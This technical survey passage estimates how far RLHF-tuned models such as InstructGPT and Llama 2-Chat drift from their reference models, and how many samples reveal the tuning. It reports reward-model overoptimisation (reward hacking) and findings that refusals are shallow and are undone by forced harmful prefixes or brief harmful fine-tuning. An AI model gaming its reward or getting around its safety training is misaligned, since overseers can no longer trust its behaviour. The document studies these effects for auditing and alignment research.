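For an exact tilt, an observer with access to both models' probabilities can subtract one log-probability from the other, without a reward model. The observer could also use the reward model instead. On any one prompt, the tilt's likelihood ratio rises with the reward, so the best test of one completion is again a reward cutoff at the reference's 95th percentile. Testing a batch with different prompts is harder, because each reward needs the right weight, which depends on β, and each prompt has its own normalising constant Z.

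A trained network is not an exact tilt, however. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, and Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that add to the KL value without affecting the reward. An observer who sees only rewards cannot detect changes of the kind Gao and colleagues describe. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the two models' reward distributions is at most D, so this observer may need many more completions than one who can compute both models' probabilities.

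## InstructGPT: a published penalty but no published KL value

OpenAI's InstructGPT models often serve as an example of how far RLHF moves a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the KL penalty weight, β, and many other training settings, but there is no KL value in its main text, appendices or tables, and no figure caption describes a plot of one. Anyone who wants a sample count for InstructGPT has to estimate D from other information, and β is a poor guide to D.

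### The published settings

The models start from GPT-3, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, each had two epochs (passes through the data) of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. The resulting model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference. The paper's preference tests compare InstructGPT with a different supervised model, trained for 16 epochs, so a published D would not have measured the distance between those two.

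Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 episodes, in 500 batches of 512. Each episode was one completion to one customer prompt. With about 31,000 distinct prompts, each prompt came up roughly eight times. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty token by token, with a coefficient β of 0.02.

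The reward is in units of log odds. If one completion scores 1 higher than another, the predicted probability that a labeler (one of about 40 contractors) prefers it is 73 per cent, or odds of e to 1. At β = 0.02, a drift of 10 nats incurs a penalty of 0.2, which equals the gain in reward that raises a completion's chance of being preferred from 50 to 55 per cent. This penalty is small, but labelers gave the best ratings to models trained with a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to those trained with a β of 0 or 2.

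The training objective for the main InstructGPT models has a third term, with a weight of 27.8, that rewards high probability on pretraining text. The optimum of that objective is not the exponential tilt, so the tilt's formula for D is at best an approximation for these models.

The preference tests give a weak lower bound on how far InstructGPT is from the 16-epoch supervised model. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answer 73.4 per cent of the time. Each judgement can be treated as a guess about which of the two answers came from InstructGPT. The data-processing inequality then implies that the KL divergences in the two directions add up to at least 0.468 × ln(0.734/0.266), or about 0.48 nats. The true sum could be far larger, since the labelers were judging quality and not trying to identify the source. If the judgements are independent, a majority vote over 11 such pairs would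 still pick out InstructGPT more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Why β does not determine D

The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence from the reference model. The KL a policy reaches also depends on how much reward each additional nat brings, and on whether training continues until that gain no longer exceeds the penalty.

For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, the exponential tilt has a KL of D = s²/(2β²), where average reward rises by s/√(2D) per additional nat, equal to the penalty β. With s = 1 and β = 0.02, D would be 1,250 nats, but that number is only an illustration and is very sensitive to s and β. Lowering s to 0.5 reduces it to about 312, and raising β to 0.2 instead reduces it to 12.5. With s = 1, the two ends of the range of β that labelers liked best, 0.01 and 0.02, give 5,000 and 1,250. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimum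 unchanged, so a coefficient means little without the spread of the rewards.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report the spread s. They shifted the rewards so that the example answers average zero, which doesn't change s. Their reward models predicted labelers' choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy. If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated and the rewards for each prompt are normal, this accuracy corresponds to an s of about 1. The estimate is rough, partly because the compared completions came from several models, not only the reference, but it suggests that s is on the order of 1.

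The problem with 1,250 nats is that a policy at that optimum would have an average reward 50 standard deviations above the reference's, far beyond the range where the normal assumption can be trusted. Example answers to customer prompts averaged 88 tokens. At that length, 1,250 nats is 14 nats per token, which makes a typical token more than a million times as probable under the tuned model as under the reference. The reward model almost certainly stops distinguishing better answers from worse ones long before the KL gets that high.

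Training also stops too early to reach the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the penalised objective, and 500 batches need not take it close. At D = 10 and s = 1, an ideal policy would gain 0.22 units of reward from the next nat, while the penalty would rise by 0.02. If InstructGPT's training was even roughly this efficient, the penalty had little effect at 10 nats, and the final D depended mostly on the learning rate and the number of batches. In a much less efficient run, the penalty would limit training at a lower KL value. A run that gained a tenth as much reward at every KL value would settle at 12.5 nats instead of the ideal policy's 1,250.

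Ouyang and colleagues also trained the smallest model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with the other settings unchanged. The model's behaviour kept changing during training even though β was constant. Its scores on two reading benchmarks, DROP and SQuADv2, started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Measurements in the same environment

The closest substitute for the missing KL value comes from Gao and colleagues, who used the InstructGPT prompts and example answers to study what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model too hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of completions with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these pairs. They then optimised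 a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model. Most experiments used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, and the KL penalty was zero in all but one set of reinforcement learning runs.

The gold score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 completions was "A sponge". The best of 100, which was still the winner at 1,000, described a tornado. The proxy scored it far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored it far lower. (Single questions are noisy, and at n = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes that the gold model liked slightly better than the sponge.)

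For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues chose a formula for the gold score using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Both KL values come from the usual best-of-n formula and so are upper bounds. With d for √D, the two fitted curves are:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient. The curve for reinforcement learning has infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes.

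Setting the derivatives to zero gives the KL values at which the gold score peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at (a/2b)², and the score returns to its starting level at four times that KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at exp(2(a/b − 1)), and the score returns to its starting level at e², or about 7.4, times that KL. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak sensitive to the reward model. If the peak is at 10 nats, reducing b by 10 per cent moves it to 16. Gao and colleagues found that b falls steadily as the proxy reward model gets larger, while a hardly changes, so a better reward model lets a policy move further before the gold score starts to fall. Policy size mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL value.

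Later research supports the general pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds it remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses information theory to derive a new law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variance. But those experiments use best-of-n and reweighted samples, so they don't show how many nats a reinforcement learning run moves from its reference model.

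### Reinforcement learning spends more KL

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. The D of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty D grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL values. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites several later studies in which best-of-n also gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than penalised reinforcement learning.

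The same improvement in quality can therefore be easier to detect when it comes from reinforcement learning, at least for an observer who can compute both models' probabilities. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise, partly because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

They also varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold score depended only on the D that a run had reached. A stronger penalty made D level off earlier, much as stopping the training earlier would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, their unpenalised runs are a fair guide to how gold reward varies with D in a penalised run like InstructGPT's, but not to the D at which InstructGPT stopped. The unpenalised runs also show why the formula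 s²/(2β²) does not work for a run that stops early, since at β = 0 it gives infinity and every one of those runs had a finite D.

### Sample counts at the peak

Gao and colleagues show the KL range of their reinforcement learning runs only in plots, but OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law gives a typical value. In settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could usually reach a KL of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. This figure was not measured on InstructGPT, and the peak is sensitive enough that other reward models would probably give different values. But it is the best available figure for how far OpenAI's researchers could usefully move a model from its reference at the time.

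At 10 nats, the number of completions an observer needs to tell the tuned model from its reference depends almost entirely on how the change is distributed. The table gives this number for several cases where D is about 10 and the observer knows both models' probabilities.

| How the tuned model differs from the reference | Both errors 5% | Both errors 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any change | 1 | 1 |
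| Best-of-60,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential tilt with normal rewards | 1 | 2 |
| One completion in ten changes, by 100 nats | 28 | 44 |
| One completion in a hundred changes, by 1,000 nats | 293 | 458 |

Training against a general reward model probably changes most answers to some degree, which would put a real run closer to the first three rows than to the last two. Neither paper reports the spread of the log-likelihood ratio, so neither confirms this. For InstructGPT, the missing spread matters more than the missing D. The lower bound for 5 per cent errors is one completion for any D above 2.65 nats, so it would be the same whether D was 8 or 80. Knowing the spread could show whether the test needs 1 completion or 293.

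D does matter earlier in training. Suppose a run reaches 10 nats, D grows as the square of the number of steps, and the log ratios are spread like those of the normal tilt. A tenth of the way through, D is 0.1 and the observer needs 55 completions to get errors down to 5 per cent. Halfway through, D is 2.5, a quarter of its final value, and three completions are enough.

### Pretrained GPT-3 as the reference

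Reinforcement learning without the pretraining term made the InstructGPT models worse at some standard benchmarks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuADv2 and 25.4 on DROP, while its tuned version scored 48.1 and 21.6. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this by holding the model closer to GPT-3. They measured the penalty from the pretrained model instead of the usual reference and raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value.

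The benchmark scores never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply at high β. The usual supervised reference gave similar results. Adding the pretraining term worked much better, bringing SQuADv2 back to 58.3 and DROP to 23.9.

On paper, a β of 2.0 keeps the tuned model very close to GPT-3. With s = 1, the optimum would be 0.125 nats from GPT-3, and an observer would need 44 completions to tell the two apart with 5 per cent error rates. Rewards probably vary more among GPT-3's own completions than among the supervised model's, which would put the optimum somewhat further from GPT-3. The run may also have stopped before reaching its optimum, because it began from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already moved away from GPT-3.

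A further explanation is that the penalty applied only to completions of customer prompts. Nearly half of those prompts asked for open-ended writing, and only 2.6 per cent asked questions about a supplied text, as DROP and SQuADv2 do. Training can therefore keep the average divergence small on customer prompts but leave it large on benchmark questions. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical to the repair, which fits this account, though they did not measure D on either kind of prompt. An auditor who tests a model with reading-comprehension passages faces the same problem, because the D in a training log comes from a different mix of prompts and may be much lower or higher than the D on the auditor's passages.

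## Llama 2-Chat: several rounds of tuning and two possible starting points

Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, went through five successive versions of RLHF, whereas InstructGPT had a single reinforcement learning run from one supervised model. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the KL coefficient β for these models, but its account of the fine-tuning, including the appendix, contains no KL value. Estimating one is harder than for InstructGPT because drift can build up over the rounds and "the model before tuning" can mean several different models.

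### The pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning began with public instruction data, then moved to a smaller set of 27,540 better examples. Next, annotators compared pairs of answers in weekly batches, making about 1.4 million comparisons in total. Meta used these to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and kept updating them as new comparisons came in.

Up to version 4, the only RLHF method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. The developers applied best-of-n to K answers per prompt from the latest model, then fine-tuned on the best answers. Until version 3, these came only from the previous version's samples. Version 3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhymes, so later rounds also used the best samples from all earlier versions. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on the best of them.

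After version 4, the developers applied PPO to the rejection-sampling checkpoint. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 completions each, or roughly 100,000 to 205,000 completions, compared with InstructGPT's 256,000. The developers used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The KL coefficient β was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 70B model and an unreleased 34B model.

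Touvron and colleagues also whitened the rewards, which normally means shifting and scaling them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This makes β easier to interpret than it is for InstructGPT, whose reward spread is unpublished. The penalty for a drift of 10 nats is a tenth of a standard deviation of reward at β = 0.01 and a twentieth at β = 0.005. But as with InstructGPT, β does not determine D.

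The paper is also unclear about which model the penalty measures drift from. It describes a penalty for diverging from "the original policy", and a few lines earlier it calls the policy to be optimised "the pretrained language model". The rejection-sampling checkpoint is a natural candidate because PPO started from it, but so is the supervised model. If it was the checkpoint, a KL value from the training log would leave out all the changes made in the rounds of rejection sampling.

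### What repeated selection could add

Suppose that after fine-tuning, a single answer from the new model has exactly the same distribution as the best of K answers from the old one. Touvron and colleagues do not say what K was, but their plots of reward against the number of samples stop at 100. With K = 100, the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats for one round.

If every round uses the same reward model, the rounds combine neatly. After one round, the chance that an answer's percentile under the supervised model is below u is u¹⁰⁰. The best of 100 such answers is below u with probability (u¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰, the same as for the best of 10,000 answers from the supervised model. Five rounds are therefore equivalent to best-of-10¹⁰, and

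D = 5 ln 100 − 1 = 22.0 nats.

Meta's reward models changed between rounds. If five reward models ranked answers in completely unrelated ways, each round would add 3.6 nats, for a total of 18.1. If a later model partly reversed an earlier one's ranking, D could fall.

D also has an upper limit that holds for any reward models. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100 samples, so one round multiplies its probability by at most 100. Five rounds multiply it by at most 10¹⁰, which limits D to 23.0 nats. Adding 100 samples from each earlier version to the pool in the last two rounds raises this limit by only about 0.02 nats.

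The total is much larger if the square root of D adds up across rounds. Drift grew roughly this way with each step in the unpenalised reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, and it grows exactly this way under repeated exponential tilts with the same normally distributed reward. Five rounds of 3.6 nats would then give (5 × 1.90)², or about 90 nats. Perfect selection from 100 samples cannot produce that much drift, so it would have to come from PPO or from fine-tuning that did something other than copy the distribution of the winning samples.

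The table shows how many samples an observer who knows both models' probabilities would need to tell the models apart in each of these cases. The per-token column assumes a response of 234 tokens, the average length in Meta's preference data, and the last row assumes a normal tilt.

| Illustration | D (nats) | Nats per token | Both errors 5% | Both errors 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of best-of-100 | 3.6 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |
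| Five rounds, unrelated rewards | 18.1 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Five rounds, same reward | 22.0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Five rounds, √D adding up | 90 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are not estimates for Llama 2-Chat, but they show that the number of rounds hardly affects the number of completions needed. After one perfect round, a single completion is already enough to tell the tuned model from its reference with 5 per cent errors. A rare but extreme change could raise the number needed, but perfect selection can't produce such a change at 3.6 nats, because no answer's log-likelihood ratio can exceed ln 100, or 4.6, and the average is not far below that.

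The real pipeline differs from perfect selection in several ways, most of which could increase D. One is sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Touvron and colleagues found that, for tuned versions of the model, the top sample out of 10 to 100 was best at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. Text sampled at these temperatures already differs from the model's output at temperature 1. If the difference were 0.05 nats per token, it would total about 12 nats over 234 tokens, more than three times what one round of selection adds.

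Fine-tuning on winners can also push D above the ceiling of 23 nats. A model that memorised the winning answer to a training prompt would give it a probability near 1, and D on that prompt would be about minus the log of the answer's probability under the old model, which could easily be over 100 nats. The ceiling doesn't apply to the smaller models, because they were trained on the 70B model's answers. Their distance from their own supervised versions therefore includes any difference between how a small model and a large one write.

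But selection can add very little on some prompts. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts at a range of temperatures. Over successive versions, the answers to factual prompts became more alike even at high temperatures, while the answers to creative prompts stayed varied. When 100 samples are nearly identical, picking the best of them barely changes the distribution. Creative prompts, such as requests for poems, are therefore better for detecting later rounds of selection than factual ones, such as questions about capital cities.

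### Distance from the supervised model and from the pretrained model

All the figures above measure distance from the supervised model. The distance from pretrained Llama 2 is a different number, and knowing the KL of each stage would not be enough to work it out. Averaging over completions from the tuned model gives

D(tuned‖pretrained) = D(tuned‖supervised) + average of [ln supervised probability − ln pretrained probability].

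The last term resembles the KL of the supervised stage but averages over what the tuned model writes instead of what the supervised model writes.

The difference can be large. Suppose that tuning affects only whether an answer opens with an apology. The pretrained model apologises 1 per cent of the time and the supervised model 50 per cent, so the supervised model's KL from the pretrained model is 1.61 nats. Reinforcement learning then moves the rate either to 99 per cent or back to 1 per cent. Both moves have a KL of 0.64 nats from the supervised model. In the first case, the final model's KL from the pretrained model is 4.50 nats, and one completion is enough to tell them apart with a 1 per cent error rate. In the second case, the KL is zero, and no number of completions can tell them apart. Adding the KLs of the two stages gives 2.25 nats in both cases, which matches neither result.

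Llama 2-Chat's training also included stages beyond supervised tuning followed by RLHF. After version 3, the developers applied Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning method that helps the model follow an instruction over many turns of conversation. For safety, they used context distillation, in which the model answers a dangerous prompt preceded by a cautionary instruction, then trains on the original prompt and its answer without that instruction. Both stages add to the distance from the supervised model, and the paper describes no KL penalty for either.

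Not all of Llama 2-Chat's safety behaviour came from supervised tuning. In the paper's comparison of an early and a late version, the second supervised version wrote a scam email requesting $10,000 when asked, while version 5 with PPO refused. On prompts like that, even the distance from a supervised model could be considerable.

Published evaluations give some weak lower bounds on the distance from the pretrained model. On the toxicity benchmark ToxiGen, a classifier flagged 24.60 per cent of the pretrained 70B model's outputs and 0.01 per cent of the chat model's. By the data-processing inequality, D on those prompts is at least 0.28 nats, and an observer who sees only the classifier's verdicts needs 11 completions to tell the models apart with 5 per cent errors. (Both models were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so the bound is for that setting.)

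Telling the models apart takes fewer samples when the requests are openly harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the 7B models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated 68.6 per cent of the pretrained model's answers as harmful and none of the chat model's. D on these prompts is therefore at least 1.16 nats, and three verdicts are enough. The full answers must contain much more information than yes-or-no verdicts, so the true D is probably far higher.

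### Where in an answer the difference lies

Researchers can find where the two models differ by computing the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. These values add up to D only if the text comes from the tuned model.

Qi and colleagues made this comparison for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, each against its pretrained version. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, and they concluded that most of the KL "budget" for safety goes on those first tokens. They measured it on harmful answers to the 330 instructions, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, meaning one stripped of its safety training. The chat models hardly ever write such answers, so the per-token values do not add up to D. The lower values at later tokens show that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

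Other experiments in the same paper support this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the pretrained model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. Forcing the chat model to begin with several tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate from near zero to over 50 per cent.

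Qi and colleagues' explanation is that human annotators rarely write examples that start to comply and then refuse, and that during RLHF the model trains on its own samples. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised. D also largely misses these cases because it averages over the tuned model's own text. A low per-token KL on harmful continuations therefore has almost no effect on D, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to get around the refusals.

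The paper also tracks how quickly fine-tuning can undo the refusals, using text from the model being fine-tuned, so the per-token values do add up to D. The reference was the original chat model. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the early tokens again changed most. The paper plots the KL by position without giving a total, but the two rates alone imply at least 3.3 nats on harmful prompts, almost as much as a perfect round of best-of-100. Judging two answers from each model as harmful or not would be enough to detect the change with a 5 per cent error rate.

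*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) ranked each token in text generated by Llama 2-Chat among the pretrained model's predictions. On average, 77.7 per cent of the tokens ranked first, and 92.2 per cent ranked in the top three. The remaining 7.8 per cent were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers, while tokens that carried factual knowledge mostly ranked first.

Small differences between the two models add up over an answer, which makes the models easier to tell apart. In a typical 234-token answer, about 34 tokens would be the pretrained model's second or third choice and 18 would rank lower. A token ranked second or third has a probability of at most 1/2, and one ranked fourth or lower has at most 1/4. The pretrained model would therefore produce all 52 with a probability of at most 2⁻⁷⁰, or about e⁻⁴⁸·⁵.

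The figure of 48.5 nats can't be taken as the D of Llama 2-Chat. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which uses the same ranking method, generates the tuned model's text greedily, always taking the most probable token. This produces a single fixed answer, which the model would rarely reproduce when sampling at random. With ordinary sampling, D would be that high only if the chat model were nearly certain of its choice at those 52 positions. Still, if the chat model were confident enough to average just 0.1 nats per token, D would be about 23 nats, as much as five perfect rounds of selection could add to the distance from the supervised model.

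*Nudging* (2024) compared the most likely next tokens of Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b with those of their tuned versions. The less certain the pretrained model was about the next token, the more often its tuned version disagreed. Disagreement at such positions usually adds fewer nats to the KL than disagreement where the pretrained model is confident, because the pretrained model already spreads its probability over several tokens. Counting changed top tokens can therefore exaggerate how far tuning has moved a model.

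### Newer models

*The Imitation Game* applied the ranking method to models trained for reasoning and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning changed token choices much more than GRPO did when both started from the same kind of base model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Many of the supervised model's changes affected what it said and how it presented it. If Llama 2-Chat followed the same pattern, the supervised stage would account for a large part of its distance from the pretrained model, and a KL value measured from the supervised model would miss that part. This is only a guess, because the two pipelines differ substantially.

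*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found similarly concentrated changes after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The divergence between the base and tuned models was near zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions with DAPO, a training recipe with no KL penalty, and at more than 98 per cent with the more tightly constrained SimpleRL. These figures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any position. KL has no such limit, so a few positions could still contribute most of D.

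Some recent safety methods try to spread the change deeper into the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think about safety before they answer, measured the KL from the base model at each position. The KL stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer on safety data, but very low on general data. An auditor who sampled only everyday prompts could need many completions to notice this kind of tuning, while a few prompts about safety might be enough.

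*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent before deciding how to respond, and where the aligned model differs from its reference depends on which reference is used. Compared with an unaligned version that uses the same format, the aligned model differs mainly during the assessment, most of all near the token that marks the decision, and the difference then fades. Compared with the base model, both versions differ sharply from the first token to the end, because the base model starts answering at once. An observer could therefore tell the aligned model from the base model by the opening alone, even on a prompt where the safety training had changed nothing.

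## Summarisation and dialogue runs that published measured KL values

The InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers give only penalty coefficients, but several other papers report how far a tuned model moved from its reference. Few state a measured KL value in the text. Most give the target KL value for training or plot the values.

### Training towards a chosen KL value

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and PPO then optimised the model against a reward model trained on their choices. The reference was GPT-2 after supervised training on books, sampled at temperature 0.7. Each continuation was 24 tokens long.

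Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target for D and let β vary. A controller computes the relative error,

e = (KL − target)/target,

limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the model has drifted too far, β rises and the penalty pulls it back. Since β changes by at most 2 per cent at each step, doubling it takes 35 steps. The style runs had about 2,000 batches, so a controller acting once per batch had plenty of time to settle.

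The KL targets for a 774-million-parameter model were 10 nats for the positive style and 6 nats for the descriptive style. A 124-million-parameter model, with an automatic sentiment classifier as its reward, had a target of 8 nats. The controller should have kept the runs near these targets, but the figures are settings, not measurements. Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the reference's 88 per cent of the time for the positive style and 86 per cent for the descriptive style. Each style had only one target, so these results can't show where quality would have peaked.

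Ziegler and colleagues also estimated the best possible reward at each KL value for the small model by reweighting samples from the reference, as an exponential tilt would. After 2 million continuations, the trained models still fell well short of that reward, but longer training closed most of the gap. A model can therefore be 8 nats from its reference without being the exponential tilt at that KL. The lower bound on the number of completions still holds for such a model, but the normal approximation is less certain because it assumes a tilt.

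Their summarisation runs used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The main text gives no KL value for these runs, but a lower bound for the news articles can be calculated from how often the models copied. The reference, pretrained GPT-2, began its summary with the article's first three words 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.6 per cent for the tuned model. By the data-processing inequality, D is therefore at least 1.25 nats. An observer who checks only whether those three words were copied needs five summaries to identify the model with a 5 per cent error rate, tossing a coin if exactly two of the five copied them.

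### What happens to quality as D grows

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The reference was a supervised model trained on the posters' own summaries. To find out how far they could optimise and still improve the summaries, they trained policies with different values of β against an early version of their reward model, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

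Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The main text shows the KL at which quality peaked only in a plot, whose caption refers readers to samples from a "KL 250" model, apparently one of the overoptimised ones. In a summary of fewer than 48 tokens, 250 nats is more than 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is at least 180 times as probable under that model as under the reference.

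In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted reward against the square root of D during the training of dialogue models and found a roughly straight line. They measured D from the initial policy, using samples drawn during training. Their explanation is that a small change in a policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, and D in proportion to the square of that size. They concluded that most of the training stayed in the range where changes are small.

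A straight line doesn't strongly support that conclusion, because with normally distributed rewards the exponential tilt gains √(2D) standard deviations of reward, which is linear in √D however large the change is. Bai and colleagues also made the bolder guess that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL value. Mroueh's upper limit, which assumes that rewards have no heavy tails, is also linear in √D.

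The line also gives the number of completions needed to detect a given improvement in reward. An ideal policy that gains g standard deviations of reward has D = g²/2, so the normal approximation for 5 per cent errors becomes 10.82/g². Detection takes 11 completions at a gain of one standard deviation, 3 at a gain of two, and 1 at a gain of 3.29 or more. Trained policies usually have a higher KL than the ideal policy at the same reward, so they should be easier to detect if their log-likelihood ratios have a similar spread.

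### Direct preference methods and newer reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same tilt without a separate reward model. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives β times the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant for each prompt. DPO trains the model to make this quantity higher for the preferred answer in each pair than for the rejected one. Because DPO trains on a fixed dataset, developers must draw samples separately to measure D.

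In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how win rate changed with D for DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit task at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as D increased. Runs with a weak constraint often reached their highest win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data. Further training lowered the win rate and raised D, making the model easier to distinguish from its reference.

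The same β led to different KL values in different models and methods. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and overoptimised almost immediately. IPO generally kept D lower than the other two methods. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in D. But a quadratic in √D, which they had used for best-of-n, did about as well, so we can't tell from these data which formula should be used to locate the peak.

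Rafailov and colleagues also estimated the reverse KL. If the reference learned from the preferred answers and writes similar ones, the average log-likelihood ratio on those answers is roughly minus the reverse KL. They computed this average on held-out data and found that the win rate also rose and fell with the square root of the estimated KL. The approximation gets worse as the preferred answers differ more from the reference's own output. But DPO already computes these ratios during training, so developers could report the same figure for held-out pairs with little extra computation.

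An observer without access to either model's probabilities can detect some of the change from output length. Rafailov and colleagues used answer length to predict the log-likelihood ratio and found that it explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference. Stiennon and colleagues' models also learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over the supervised model.

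KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) trains a model to predict how much reward, after KL penalties, will follow from each possible next token, and derives the policy from those predictions. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared it with PPO on the Reddit task and Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They varied the KL coefficient and plotted each run's final reward against its D on held-out prompts. The two algorithms gave very similar results. Reward did not rise steadily with D, which they attribute largely to training noise.

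GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's answers on both tasks at every coefficient tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the margins are uncertain. If the preference is real, two models with about the same reward and KL value can still differ in quality.

Published KL values may also be lower, on average, than those from all the runs that developers tried. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes using PPO to train a model to write in several styles at once and discarding every run that finished with a KL above 20 nats, because higher values tended to go with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

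### Sample counts for the published values

Each pair of counts in the table gives the number of completions needed for 5 per cent errors and then for 1 per cent errors. None of the KL values was read from a plot. Where a paper's main text only plots D, the table has a note instead of a count.

| Run | Model size | Reference | Completion | D (nats) | Where quality peaks | Floor, 5% / 1% | Normal, 5% / 1% |
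|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive style | 774M | GPT-2 tuned on books | 24 tokens | 6 (target) | One target tested | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Same paper, classifier reward | 124M | GPT-2 tuned on books | 24 tokens | 8 (target) | No human judgements | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Same paper, positive style | 774M | GPT-2 tuned on books | 24 tokens | 10 (target) | One target tested | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
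| Stiennon and colleagues, "KL 250" model | 1.3B or 6.7B | Supervised summariser | Under 48 tokens | 250 (label) | Plotted, apparently well below 250 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Amini and colleagues, DPO | GPT-2 | GPT-2 tuned on film reviews | Film review | 6.76 (measured) | Not studied | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
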